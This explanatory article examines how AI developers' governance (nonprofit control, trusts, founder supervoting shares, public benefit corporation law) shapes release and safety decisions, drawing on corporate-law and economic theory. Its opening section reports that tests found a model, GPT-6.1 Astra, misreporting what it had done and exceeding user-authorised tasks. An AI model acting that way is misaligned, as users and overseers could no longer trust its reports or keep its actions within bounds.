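# How AI companies with nonprofit, state, founder and employee power decide on releases and safety

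## Who decides whether an AI model is released

Once an AI developer has trained a model, it must decide whether to release it, which means offering it to the public or to paying customers, with or without restrictions. In most companies, executives make such decisions and answer to a board of directors elected by shareholders. Several leading AI developers differ. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the founders of Meta and Alphabet control those companies through supervoting shares, which carry votes far out of proportion to their value. Employees, suppliers, customers and governments are mostly outside the formal chain of authority, but they can make a release difficult, and governments can make it unlawful.

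In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal could not identify in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI could have released the model anyway, offered it to a small group of customers or delayed it for more training, but it shelved the release on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference.

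Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision not to release the model as a trade-off. OpenAI probably gave up less than a company with a single product would have. It had introduced two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and its spokesperson promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jain also distinguished between safety inside the company and the "extremely high bar" for models that reach users, so the decision doesn't settle whether staff can keep using the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. All four outlets attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole, and none names the person or committee that made it.

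### From shareholders to executives

OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter. They cannot order the company to release or withdraw a product. The board directs the business and appoints the chief executive, who runs it day to day and delegates some decisions to others, such as a head of safety systems.

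Under company law, a board can decide for itself whether to release a model, or leave the decision to a committee or the chief executive. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Shareholders who dislike a decision can vote for other directors, sell their shares or sue.

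A lawsuit would have to rest on directors' fiduciary duties, which are the legal duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, not for their own gain. Courts apply both duties with restraint under the business judgment rule. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), Delaware's Supreme Court described the rule as a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A court does not consider whether the decision was wise unless a shareholder first rebuts that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence in how the directors gathered information.

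Suppose a board receives test results like those for GPT-6.1 Astra, questions the safety staff and decides not to release the model. The rule protects the directors even if a rival then takes the company's customers. It would also protect them if they had read the same results and approved a lawful release. They would be at greater risk of liability if a director held a large stake in a competitor, or if the board had never arranged to receive safety information. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, the same court let a suit go ahead because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors therefore have a legal duty to monitor the central risks of their business, but they can largely decide how to respond.

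### Votes and money

Shares usually combine control rights and economic rights. Control rights are powers to make decisions, such as electing directors or vetoing a transaction. Economic rights are claims on dividends, sale proceeds and gains in share value. A company can separate the two by issuing more than one class of share.

Suppose investors own 90 Class A shares in a company, with one vote each, and the founder owns 10 Class B shares, with ten votes each. Every share earns the same dividend. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, which is enough to choose the board alone, but a claim to only 10% of the profits. If holding back a model costs the company $50 million in profit, the founder bears $5 million of the loss and the investors bear $45 million. The founder can therefore hold back a model out of concern for safety, or rush one to market to beat a rival, with investors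 bearing most of any loss.

Anthropic has gone further in separating votes from economic rights. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock-market listing, provides for a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no economic rights. Their claim on the company's profits comes from other shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each Amodei sibling's holding at about 3.2% of the publicly traded class after the offering. Google and Amazon hold shares with economic rights but no vote.

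### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic is also a PBC. A PBC is a for-profit company, and most ordinary company law applies to it unchanged. The main difference is that Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

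The statute does not rank or weight the three interests. Under its version of the business judgment rule, directors satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a director without a conflict of interest balances the interests badly, that alone does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says otherwise. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

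At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement sets out the objectives and the standards for measuring progress that the board has chosen, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The company need not publish the statement or hire an outside certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it. A developer could therefore comply without ever telling its shareholders which test results would stop a release.

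Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. According to Open Casebook, an ordinary corporation has no such minimum for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf.

Listing greatly reduces the shareholding that plaintiffs need to sue a public benefit corporation (PBC). In an unlisted PBC worth $1 trillion, they would need shares worth $20 billion. Anthropic has traded publicly since 19 November 2026, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives a closing price of $106.45 on 30 November. At that price, plaintiffs would need about 18,800 shares, worth about $2 million, which many funds and some individuals could afford.

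Users and bystanders cannot bring this kind of suit even if a model harms them, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of their interests. They have to rely on other law. Fortune mentions, for example, wrongful death suits that families have brought against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in self-harm and violence.

The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may spend money on safety, or give up revenue for it, without having to show that shareholders will gain in the end, but it is not obliged to do either. If the board shelves a profitable model and a shareholder sues, claiming it gave too little weight to returns, the directors win if they were informed and disinterested. The same test protects them if they release the model and a shareholder claims they gave too little weight to the public. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor and co-author of a 2026 paper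 on AI governance, argues that OpenAI's conversion to a PBC leaves its underlying governance problem unsolved.

Anthropic used this freedom on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pre-training, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. He also announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model that "advances the frontier" in research on improving later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that a security incident caused it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, but Lotz and WPXI, covering the same essay, mention only the training delay.

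The PBC statute did not require any of this, and a board that had started training on schedule would also have met its duty. There was no clear sign that investors objected to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although a single day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of what investors thought.

Outsiders could hardly have predicted the decision from Anthropic's legal form. A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concluded from the registration statement that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay partly contradicts that conclusion. In his essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has a longer record of giving up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes does not. Both descriptions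 are compatible with the balancing duty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". PBC law makes it safer for directors to hold a model back, but any requirement to do so must come from elsewhere.

### Four ways to influence a release

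People who want a say in whether a model is released can try to choose who decides, veto the decision, set legal conditions for it, or threaten to withdraw something the company needs.

Appointing directors is the most general of these powers and usually the slowest. Those who elect a board influence decisions about particular models indirectly, by choosing directors with certain views and because the chief executive knows the board can dismiss him or her. Ordinary investors may lack this power. Anthropic warned prospective investors that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*).

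A veto applies to a single decision. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can stop a model's release. The holder of a veto cannot design the product or set the research budget, but can often negotiate for safeguards in return for approval. A veto is of little use if its holder learns the test results only after the launch, or has to rely on a summary by the team that wants to release the model.

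Legal conditions apply no matter who runs the company. Legislatures and regulators set most of them, and a company can add its own through its charter or contracts. Lotz writes that US states have so far led on AI regulation. Amodei has asked for more at the federal level, including mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and rules that block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. The agreement that Anthropic and other developers signed with President Trump in September 2026 is weaker because the companies only promise to police themselves.

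Employees, investors, cloud companies and customers can put pressure on an AI company without any formal right to decide, by threatening to leave, refuse new money, decline to supply more computing power or go elsewhere. Such a threat is credible if the loss would hurt the company badly and whoever makes the threat could bear the consequences of carrying it out. Anthropic's finances suggest that its researchers have more of this leverage than new investors do. According to thezvi's reading of the registration statement, the company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue for each of them, so losing even a small team of researchers could be expensive. It also still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141 billion raised, so it could go a long time without new investors.

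Anthropic's need for computing power creates outside pressure to release models. Google and Amazon have no votes at the company, but it depends on their data centres. It has committed to spending $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It needs revenue to meet these commitments, and an unreleased model earns none from customers. The other three powers can also push towards release. For example, a trust could appoint directors who favour fast releases, and a government could make speed a condition of a contract.

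The table lists only the main holders of each power at seven developers in late 2026, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The entry "board and chief executive" means that the ordinary chain of authority applies.

| Developer | Appoints the deciders | Can veto a release | Sets legal conditions | Can withdraw something needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | PBC charter; attorneys general of Delaware and California; EU and US state law | Employees; Microsoft and other cloud suppliers; customers |
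| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust for most directors, co-founders for the rest | Board and chief executive | PBC charter; EU and US state law | Employees; Google, Amazon and Microsoft as cloud suppliers; customers |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Board and chief executive | EU and US state law | Employees; advertisers; cloud customers |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, as chief executive | EU and US state law | Employees; advertisers; chip suppliers |
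| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Musk, as chief executive | EU and US state law | Employees; US government as a customer |
| Mistral | Founders and private investors | Board and chief executive | EU and French law | Investors; business and state customers |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng | Chinese regulators, for public services in China | Chinese law | Employees; chip suppliers, within US export rules |

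## What a company run only for its shareholders would do

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders, within the law. A developer run this way would hold back some models, because an accident can cost shareholders money through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. It would not hold one back to protect people outside the company unless the law required it or shareholders gained from it. Defenders of shareholder primacy accept this and expect the law to protect everyone else.

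### The case for shareholder primacy

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the best-known defence of running a company for its shareholders, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) describes a corporate executive as the owners' employee, obliged to do what they want. Usually they want the company to make as much money as it can while obeying the law and what he calls "ethical custom". If they want something else, as when a group of people sets up a hospital, the manager must serve that purpose instead.

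Friedman objects to executives who choose a company's purpose themselves. If an executive spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. Friedman compares this with imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which in a democracy is the government's job. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who withholds a lawful and profitable model to protect strangers is taxing the shareholders based on their own view of the danger. Friedman adds that executives are seldom experts on the social problems they want to solve. This objection is weaker for AI, since a developer's safety staff may know more about a new model than any official does.

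He does not object to safety spending that pays for itself, or to a sole owner giving up profit, since the money is the owner's. But a founder who controls a company through supervoting shares while owning only a small part of it would mostly be spending other people's money.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, use the term "agency costs" for what it costs owners to leave decisions to someone else. These include the owners' spending on monitoring, the manager's spending on assurances of good conduct, and the remaining loss from the manager's decisions that the owners would not have made. A founder who owns a whole company bears the full cost of a wasteful project, but only 10% of it after selling 90% of the shares. Investors foresee this and offer less for the shares, so the founder pays for the expected waste when selling and has a reason to accept monitoring.

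A single measurable goal makes managers easier to monitor. Shareholders can compare a company's profits and share price with those of its rivals, whereas a manager with several goals can excuse a bad result on one by pointing to another. A chief executive who postpones a model for safety may be preventing an accident or hiding that the model is late and not very good. Shareholders who never see the test results can't tell which. Still, agency theory does not imply that shareholder control is best for every business. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) attributes to Jensen the view that organisational forms differ in how well they contain conflicts of interest, so different activities suit different forms.

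Hansmann and Kraakman (2001) give the fullest legal version of the argument in *The End of History for Corporate Law*. They hold that companies should serve society as a whole and that shareholders' interests deserve no more weight than anyone else's. But they claim that managers serve society best when they answer to shareholders alone.

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shareholders need control because they receive whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else, and a contract cannot adequately protect that claim. If their control is strong and exclusive, shareholders have good reason to raise the company's value. Other groups can rely on contracts and regulation: workers on labour law, consumers on product safety rules and liability, and the public on environmental law and mass tort suits. Even where those protections have gaps, Hansmann and Kraakman think giving other groups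 a say in running the company would cause more problems than it solved.

Hansmann and Kraakman also predicted that company law everywhere would converge on the shareholder model. Welsh, Spender and colleagues (2014), in *The end of the 'End of History for Corporate Law'?*, reply that in many respects it has not, and that stakeholder models remain important. For AI, the weaker part of Hansmann and Kraakman's argument is its reliance on protection from outside the company. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang writes that the Trump administration has rejected proposals for rigorous mandatory safety testing, arguing that such rules would make the United States lose its race with China. EU and state laws fill some of the gap. But a US developer could do exactly what Hansmann and Kraakman recommend while the government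 failed to provide much of the protection they assign to it.

### When a delay pays

Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend three more months testing and repairing it. Let p₀ be the probability of a serious accident if it releases now, and p₁ the probability if it waits. Let L be the loss the company itself would bear in an accident, and C the profit it gives up by waiting. On average, releasing now costs the company p₀ × L, and waiting costs it C + p₁ × L. Waiting is cheaper when

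(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

The company delays a release only if the resulting fall in the probability of an accident, multiplied by the company's own loss from an accident, exceeds the cost of the delay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-month delay costs $2.4 billion and cuts the risk of an accident from 4% to 1%. An accident would do $100 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $20 billion. The delay reduces the company's expected loss by 3% of $20 billion, or $0.6 billion. That is less than the delay costs, so the company releases the model. Society's expected loss would fall by 3% of $100 billion, or $3 billion, so waiting would be better for society. The company would wait only if it bore more than $80 billion of the harm, since 3% of $80 billion is $2.4 billion.

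This simplifies by treating the company's lost profit as society's whole loss from the delay. Users lose the benefit of the model for three months, which may be worth more to them than they would have paid. But some of the company's lost profit goes to its rivals, so society does not lose it.

The same company would wait if the delay cut the risk by more than 12 percentage points, because 12% of $20 billion is $2.4 billion. A developer that shelves a model with obvious defects, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, may therefore be doing what its shareholders would want. Only a delay that costs shareholders more than it saves them is evidence of another influence. Directors could lawfully choose such a delay, especially at a public benefit corporation, but the release rule covers only shareholders' financial interests.

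### Why the company bears only part of the harm

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested in the company but do not have to pay its debts. If a court awards victims more than the company owns, part of the award goes unpaid.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000 either way. So an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

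In Shavell's model, a person or company chooses a level of care that costs x and reduces the probability of an accident to p(x). If an accident would do harm H, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × H. Someone whose assets are less than H has less to lose than the harm they could do, and so may take less care. Under strict liability, where whoever causes an accident must pay for it, those with very few assets take no care, and care increases with assets.

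A negligence rule works better because it requires payment only from those who failed to take due care. Suppose the company's $20 billion loss consists entirely of damages and equals everything it owns, and that courts regard the three months of testing as due care. If the company waits, it owes nothing even if an accident follows. If it releases at once, it has a 4% chance of losing $20 billion. Waiting therefore saves it $0.8 billion in expected damages instead of $0.6 billion. That is still too little to justify the delay, but the assets the company would need for waiting to be worthwhile fall from $80 billion to $60 billion. The improvement depends on courts knowing how much testing was enough, which is hard to judge for a new technology.

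The largest developers are less exposed to Shavell's problem than his examples might suggest. Even before its listing, Anthropic held more in cash and short-term investments than the entire harm in the example. A company that rich could still pay for only a fifth of the harm if victims could not trace their losses to one model or prove that more testing would have prevented them. The limit on assets would matter even to Anthropic in an accident that did trillions of dollars of damage, and to a small developer in a much smaller one.

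Shavell considers compulsory insurance as one remedy. Suppose the law makes the company liable for the full $100 billion and requires it to insure the whole amount. A fair premium would be $4 billion for an immediate release and $1 billion after the delay. Waiting would save the company $3 billion, which is more than the delay costs, so it would wait. But if the insurer can't tell whether the company has done the extra testing, it charges the same premium either way, and the company releases at once. In that case the company has less reason to wait than it would without insurance, because its own $20 billion is no longer at stake.

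A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, notes that this may undesirably exclude some parties. A small laboratory, for example, might be able to pay for the average harm it causes but not for the worst accident. Direct regulation avoids both problems by forbidding release until the developer has done the testing, provided the regulator knows which tests to require.

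### How rivals raise the cost of waiting

The cost of delay depends on what other developers do. If a rival launches during the three months and wins customers who never come back, the delay might cost the company $4.8 billion instead of $2.4 billion. Waiting would then be profitable only if the company had to bear more than $160 billion of the accident's harm. Since the accident does only $100 billion of harm, the company would release the model immediately even if it were liable for all of it. The delay might still be better for society, because much of the extra $2.4 billion goes to the rival. But if the rival's model is just as dangerous, some of the risk moves to the rival along with the customers.

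*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

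If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that reduces its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because capability then matters more to winning and cutting safety matters less.

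The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to full safety. A leader with a close rival is therefore less careful than one far ahead. AI developers are closer to this case than to one where teams don't know the capabilities, because they publish test scores and so have a fair idea of where they stand.

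The model has one race with one winner, while real developers release AI systems repeatedly and share the market, so its percentages are not forecasts. In the model, every team suffers fully from a disaster, whoever causes it, and the teams still cut safety. This shows that liability alone can't remove the pressure to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects or common aims, and say that coordination could also let teams agree to take more care than they would in the race.

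### Reputation and customers

An accident can cost a company much more than any court award. Zhang argues in the Korea Times that stock-market listings will give investors a stronger interest in safety, because catastrophic accidents, lawsuits and investigations could wipe out the value of their shares. In the example, these losses would have to raise the company's own share of the harm from $20 billion to more than $80 billion. That is quite possible for a very large company. A company worth $1 trillion would only need to suffer a lasting fall of just over 8% in its value.

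This is the best reply to the charge that shareholder-run developers will be reckless, but it depends on a prediction about investors, and Zhang does not measure how they have reacted to AI accidents. A company's concern for its reputation also protects outsiders only if people learn which company's model caused an accident. If one accident discredits the whole industry, a careful developer's reputation suffers for its rivals' mistakes, so being careful does less to protect it.

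Customers can also reduce the cost of delay. Few businesses want a model that exceeds its instructions or misreports what it has done, two of the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. If they would not have bought the model with those faults, the developer loses little by fixing them before release. In the example, the cost of delay would have to fall from $2.4 billion to less than $0.6 billion for delay to benefit shareholders. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. A company that buys a coding model cares whether the model deletes files, but may not care whether it could help a stranger attack a hospital.

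### Shareholders who own the rest of the market

Many investors hold small stakes in many companies, often through index funds. Such an investor may lose more from an AI accident than the developer does, for instance if the accident shuts down banks and retailers in the same portfolio. Hansen and Lott conclude in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* that these shareholders want companies to maximise the value of the whole portfolio. Condon (2021) uses the idea in *Externalities and the Common Owner* to explain why institutional investors have pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions.

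Suppose the developer's owners also own companies that would bear half of the $80 billion of outside harm. An accident would cost these owners $20 billion through the developer and $40 billion through their other holdings, or $60 billion in total. The delay is worth 3% of that to them, or $1.8 billion. This is three times its value to the developer alone but still less than the $2.4 billion it costs, so they would release the model too.

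The result changes if the shareholders also own the developer's rivals. When more than $0.6 billion of the profit the developer loses by delaying goes to other companies they own, the delay costs them less than $1.8 billion, and they should prefer to wait. In the racing model's terms, common ownership reduces enmity. It may also reduce competition, since managers who care about their rivals' profits have less reason to keep prices down.

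But portfolio owners often lack the votes to act on these interests. Dharmapala and Khanna (2021) point out in *Controlling Externalities* that most firms around the world have a controlling shareholder, whose own investments matter more to the firm's decisions than an index fund's. In a global sample of large technology-focused firms, they report that controllers held between about 50% and almost 100% of their wealth in their own firm. A founder whose fortune is nearly all in one developer loses little through other holdings when that developer causes harm, and gains little when a rival wins its customers. Even a fully diversified investor would count only harm that reduced the value of investments, and much of the harm from an accident could be to people's health or fall on people with no investments.

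### Shareholders who care about more than money

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) accepts that a company should serve its shareholders but argues that they want more than money. People pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. If someone would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage, they may want a company they own shares in to do the same.

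Friedman would say that the company should earn the money and let shareholders give it to causes they choose. Hart and Zingales agree when making money and doing good are separate activities, as with corporate gifts to charity, but disagree when shareholders cannot undo the harm afterwards. They give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines, where stopping the sales may prevent more deaths than paying out the profits for shareholders to spend on gun control. Releasing a dangerous model early is similar, because donating the extra profit cannot reverse an accident.

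In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage d to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ between 0, for someone who ignores it, and 1, for someone who counts it like a loss of their own. The extra profit and the damage that a shareholder feels responsible for both grow with the size of his or her stake, so the size of the stake drops out of the decision. A shareholder votes for the clean action if

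λ > (profit from the dirty action − profit from the clean action) / d

In the release example, the dirty action is to release at once. This earns the company $1.8 billion more on average than waiting, because delay costs it $2.4 billion and saves it $0.6 billion. It also adds $2.4 billion (3% of $80 billion) to the expected harm to outsiders. Shareholders therefore vote to wait if they count a dollar of harm to strangers as more than 75 cents of their own money ($1.8 billion divided by $2.4 billion). That is a high threshold, though it doesn't require them to weigh strangers' losses equally with their own. It falls as the outside harm grows or the delay becomes cheaper.

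Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders apply these weights only to decisions for which they feel responsible. Someone who would vote against an early release might still pay full price for shares in a developer that had already gone ahead with one. If so, ethical investors will not make a careless developer's shares any cheaper, and can affect its conduct only by voting or through directors who follow their wishes. Some evidence suggests that investors will use this influence. *The New Corporate Governance*, by Hart and Zingales, starts from a sharp rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may reduce a company's market value.

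Shareholders would find it difficult to vote on individual releases, because they would need test results that developers keep confidential and would have to decide within weeks. They could more easily vote in advance on a safety framework, the published policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that directors asked to consider ethics could use it as an excuse to serve themselves, and a vote on a written policy would make that harder. But ordinary shareholders could not outvote the founders of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, so the result at these companies would depend on how much weight the founders give to harm to other people.

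## How companies with several controlling groups decide

At many AI developers, several groups besides the founders can help or hinder a release, and some care more than others about harm to people outside the company. Coalition accounts explain the company's decision as the result of bargaining among these groups. The main accounts differ on who bargains, what rule ends the bargaining and whether outsiders count at all.

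### Bargaining inside the company

Richard Cyert and James March (1963), in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, treat a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers, customers and regulators. They argue that individuals have goals but groups do not, and that the coalition's members bargain over what the company will do. Some members cooperate in return for money, and others in return for a promise about policy. A safety researcher might accept less pay than a rival offers because the founders have promised that outside testers will examine every model before launch. March had earlier described the executive as a political broker who cannot settle such conflicts just by paying people.

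Cyert and March think the members rarely settle their conflicts for good. Each department works on its own problem, and managers take the first option that meets all the current targets instead of searching for the best one. When two targets clash, they attend to one first and the other later. A manufacturer may keep production steady for a while to suit the factory, then turn to customers' special orders to suit the sales staff.

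On this theory, executives at an AI developer release a model once it meets the minimum targets they are attending to at the time. Those will mostly be safety targets after an accident and growth targets after a rival's launch. The same developer could therefore hold back one model and hurry the next, even if the costs and risks were identical. A rich company can also hire enough testers to satisfy the safety staff without moving the launch date. Cyert and March call such spare resources "organisational slack". When slack runs out, conflicts that money had hidden become visible. The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any release afterwards. To test it, an observer would have to know beforehand which target had the executives' attention.

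In *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984), R. Edward Freeman defines stakeholders broadly, as anyone who can affect what a company achieves or is affected by its pursuit of its objectives. Managers still make the decisions, but Freeman wants them to identify these groups, work out each group's stake and power, and plan how to deal with each. He would expect a developer to consult these groups well before a launch and change the product to meet their concerns.

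Freeman gives no formula for trading one group's interests against another's. A cloud company can stop an AI launch by withholding computing power. A hospital patient may have more at stake if a criminal uses the model to attack the hospital, but cannot put pressure on the developer. Managers who read Freeman as advice on strategy will listen to the cloud company and may forget the patient. If they read him as making a moral claim, they must consider both and decide for themselves how much weight to give each.

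### The board as mediator

Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, give the final decision to a board that takes orders from none of the groups. They start with two researchers who want to develop a drug together. Each must put in time and skill that will be wasted if the venture fails, and nobody will be able to tell how much each contributed. If they fix their shares in advance, each has a reason to slack. If they wait to divide the profit, they may waste it fighting over who gets what. If one researcher owns the venture, she can keep most of the profit or threaten to sell the venture, so the other will hesitate to commit years of work.

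Blair and Stout, building on a model by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, propose that both researchers hand control to an outsider who has no such investment to protect. They argue that the board of directors plays this part in a public corporation. Shareholders, executives, employees and sometimes creditors or a local community each give up control because the others would not otherwise commit their money or careers. To keep the essential members from leaving, the directors must give each of them somewhat more than he or she could get elsewhere. Beyond that minimum, the division can be very unequal and may depend more on political power than on economics.

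A mediating board would hesitate to release a profitable model if researchers it could not replace would resign in protest. A company run for its shareholders would also try to keep them, but only if keeping them earned more than it cost. A mediating board can go further and give staff part of the shareholders' gains. It would seldom need to vote on a release. Blair and Stout expect people lower down to settle most disputes, because unresolved ones go to directors who may be erratic or badly informed. Strangers whom the model might hurt have invested nothing in the company, so the board would consider them only if harming them might drive away a member of the team.

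Blair and Stout limit their theory to public companies without a controlling owner. They cite Apple, whose board removed co-founder Steve Jobs from management in 1985. A founder with enough supervoting shares can prevent such a removal, so the theory fits Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX poorly. It also fits OpenAI poorly because a nonprofit controls the company. Anthropic is a closer match because of its trust, although its co-founders hold most of the votes on general matters. *Team Production Revisited* (2021) finds that the theory still describes companies well in general, even though shareholders gained considerable power in the two decades after the theory was published.

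### Owners who want different things

Before arguing for shareholder control with Kraakman, Hansmann (1996) asked in *The Ownership of Enterprise* why some companies belong to investors and others to their workers, customers or suppliers. He uses "patrons" for everyone who buys from a company or sells it supplies, labour or anything else it needs. In his theory, a company works best when it is owned by the group that minimises the sum of the owners' costs of running it and the other patrons' costs of dealing with it by contract. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) divides the costs of ownership into those of bearing risk, controlling managers and making decisions collectively.

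Owners find it harder to make good decisions together when their interests differ. Even employees may disagree, because older workers may prefer a cautious policy while younger ones accept more risk for a higher return. Owners usually settle such disagreements by voting. According to *The ownership of firms* (2018), a summary of Hansmann's argument, majority voting tends to favour the median patron, whereas the efficient choice depends on the average patron's preferences. Market dealing is even less efficient because it satisfies the marginal patron, the one closest to going elsewhere.

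Suppose three groups of customers own equal shares of a developer. An extra month of testing would cost each group $3 million. It would be worth $1 million to the first group, $2 million to the second and $12 million to the third. The first two would vote against it, even though it would be worth $15 million to the three groups together and cost them $9 million.

Hansmann's theory implies that an AI developer whose owners have different interests will decide slowly and release a model when the median owner wants to. It also implies that the developer will be under pressure to give control to one like-minded group and leave the others to rely on contracts. The theory leaves out bystanders, because they neither buy from the company nor sell to it.

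### Adding up everyone's gains

Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, try to make precise the view that a company should serve all its stakeholders. In their model, the company maximizes the sum of the benefits to its stakeholders, rather than having them bargain. They cite a survey in which 97% of chief executives in Japan and 84% in Germany held the stakeholder view, while 76% in the United States and 70% in Britain put shareholders first, as most economists have.

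Suppose a desert town has only one seller of fresh produce, who can pay for better refrigeration to make spoilage less likely. The seller stops spending when another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of expected profit. But customers also lose when the food spoils, because it was worth more to them than its price. If a day's produce earns $1,000 and is worth $1,600 to customers, a refrigerator that cuts the risk of spoilage by one percentage point saves the seller an average of $10 a day and the whole town $16. If the refrigerator costs $12 a day, the seller does not buy it, even though it would save the town more than it costs.

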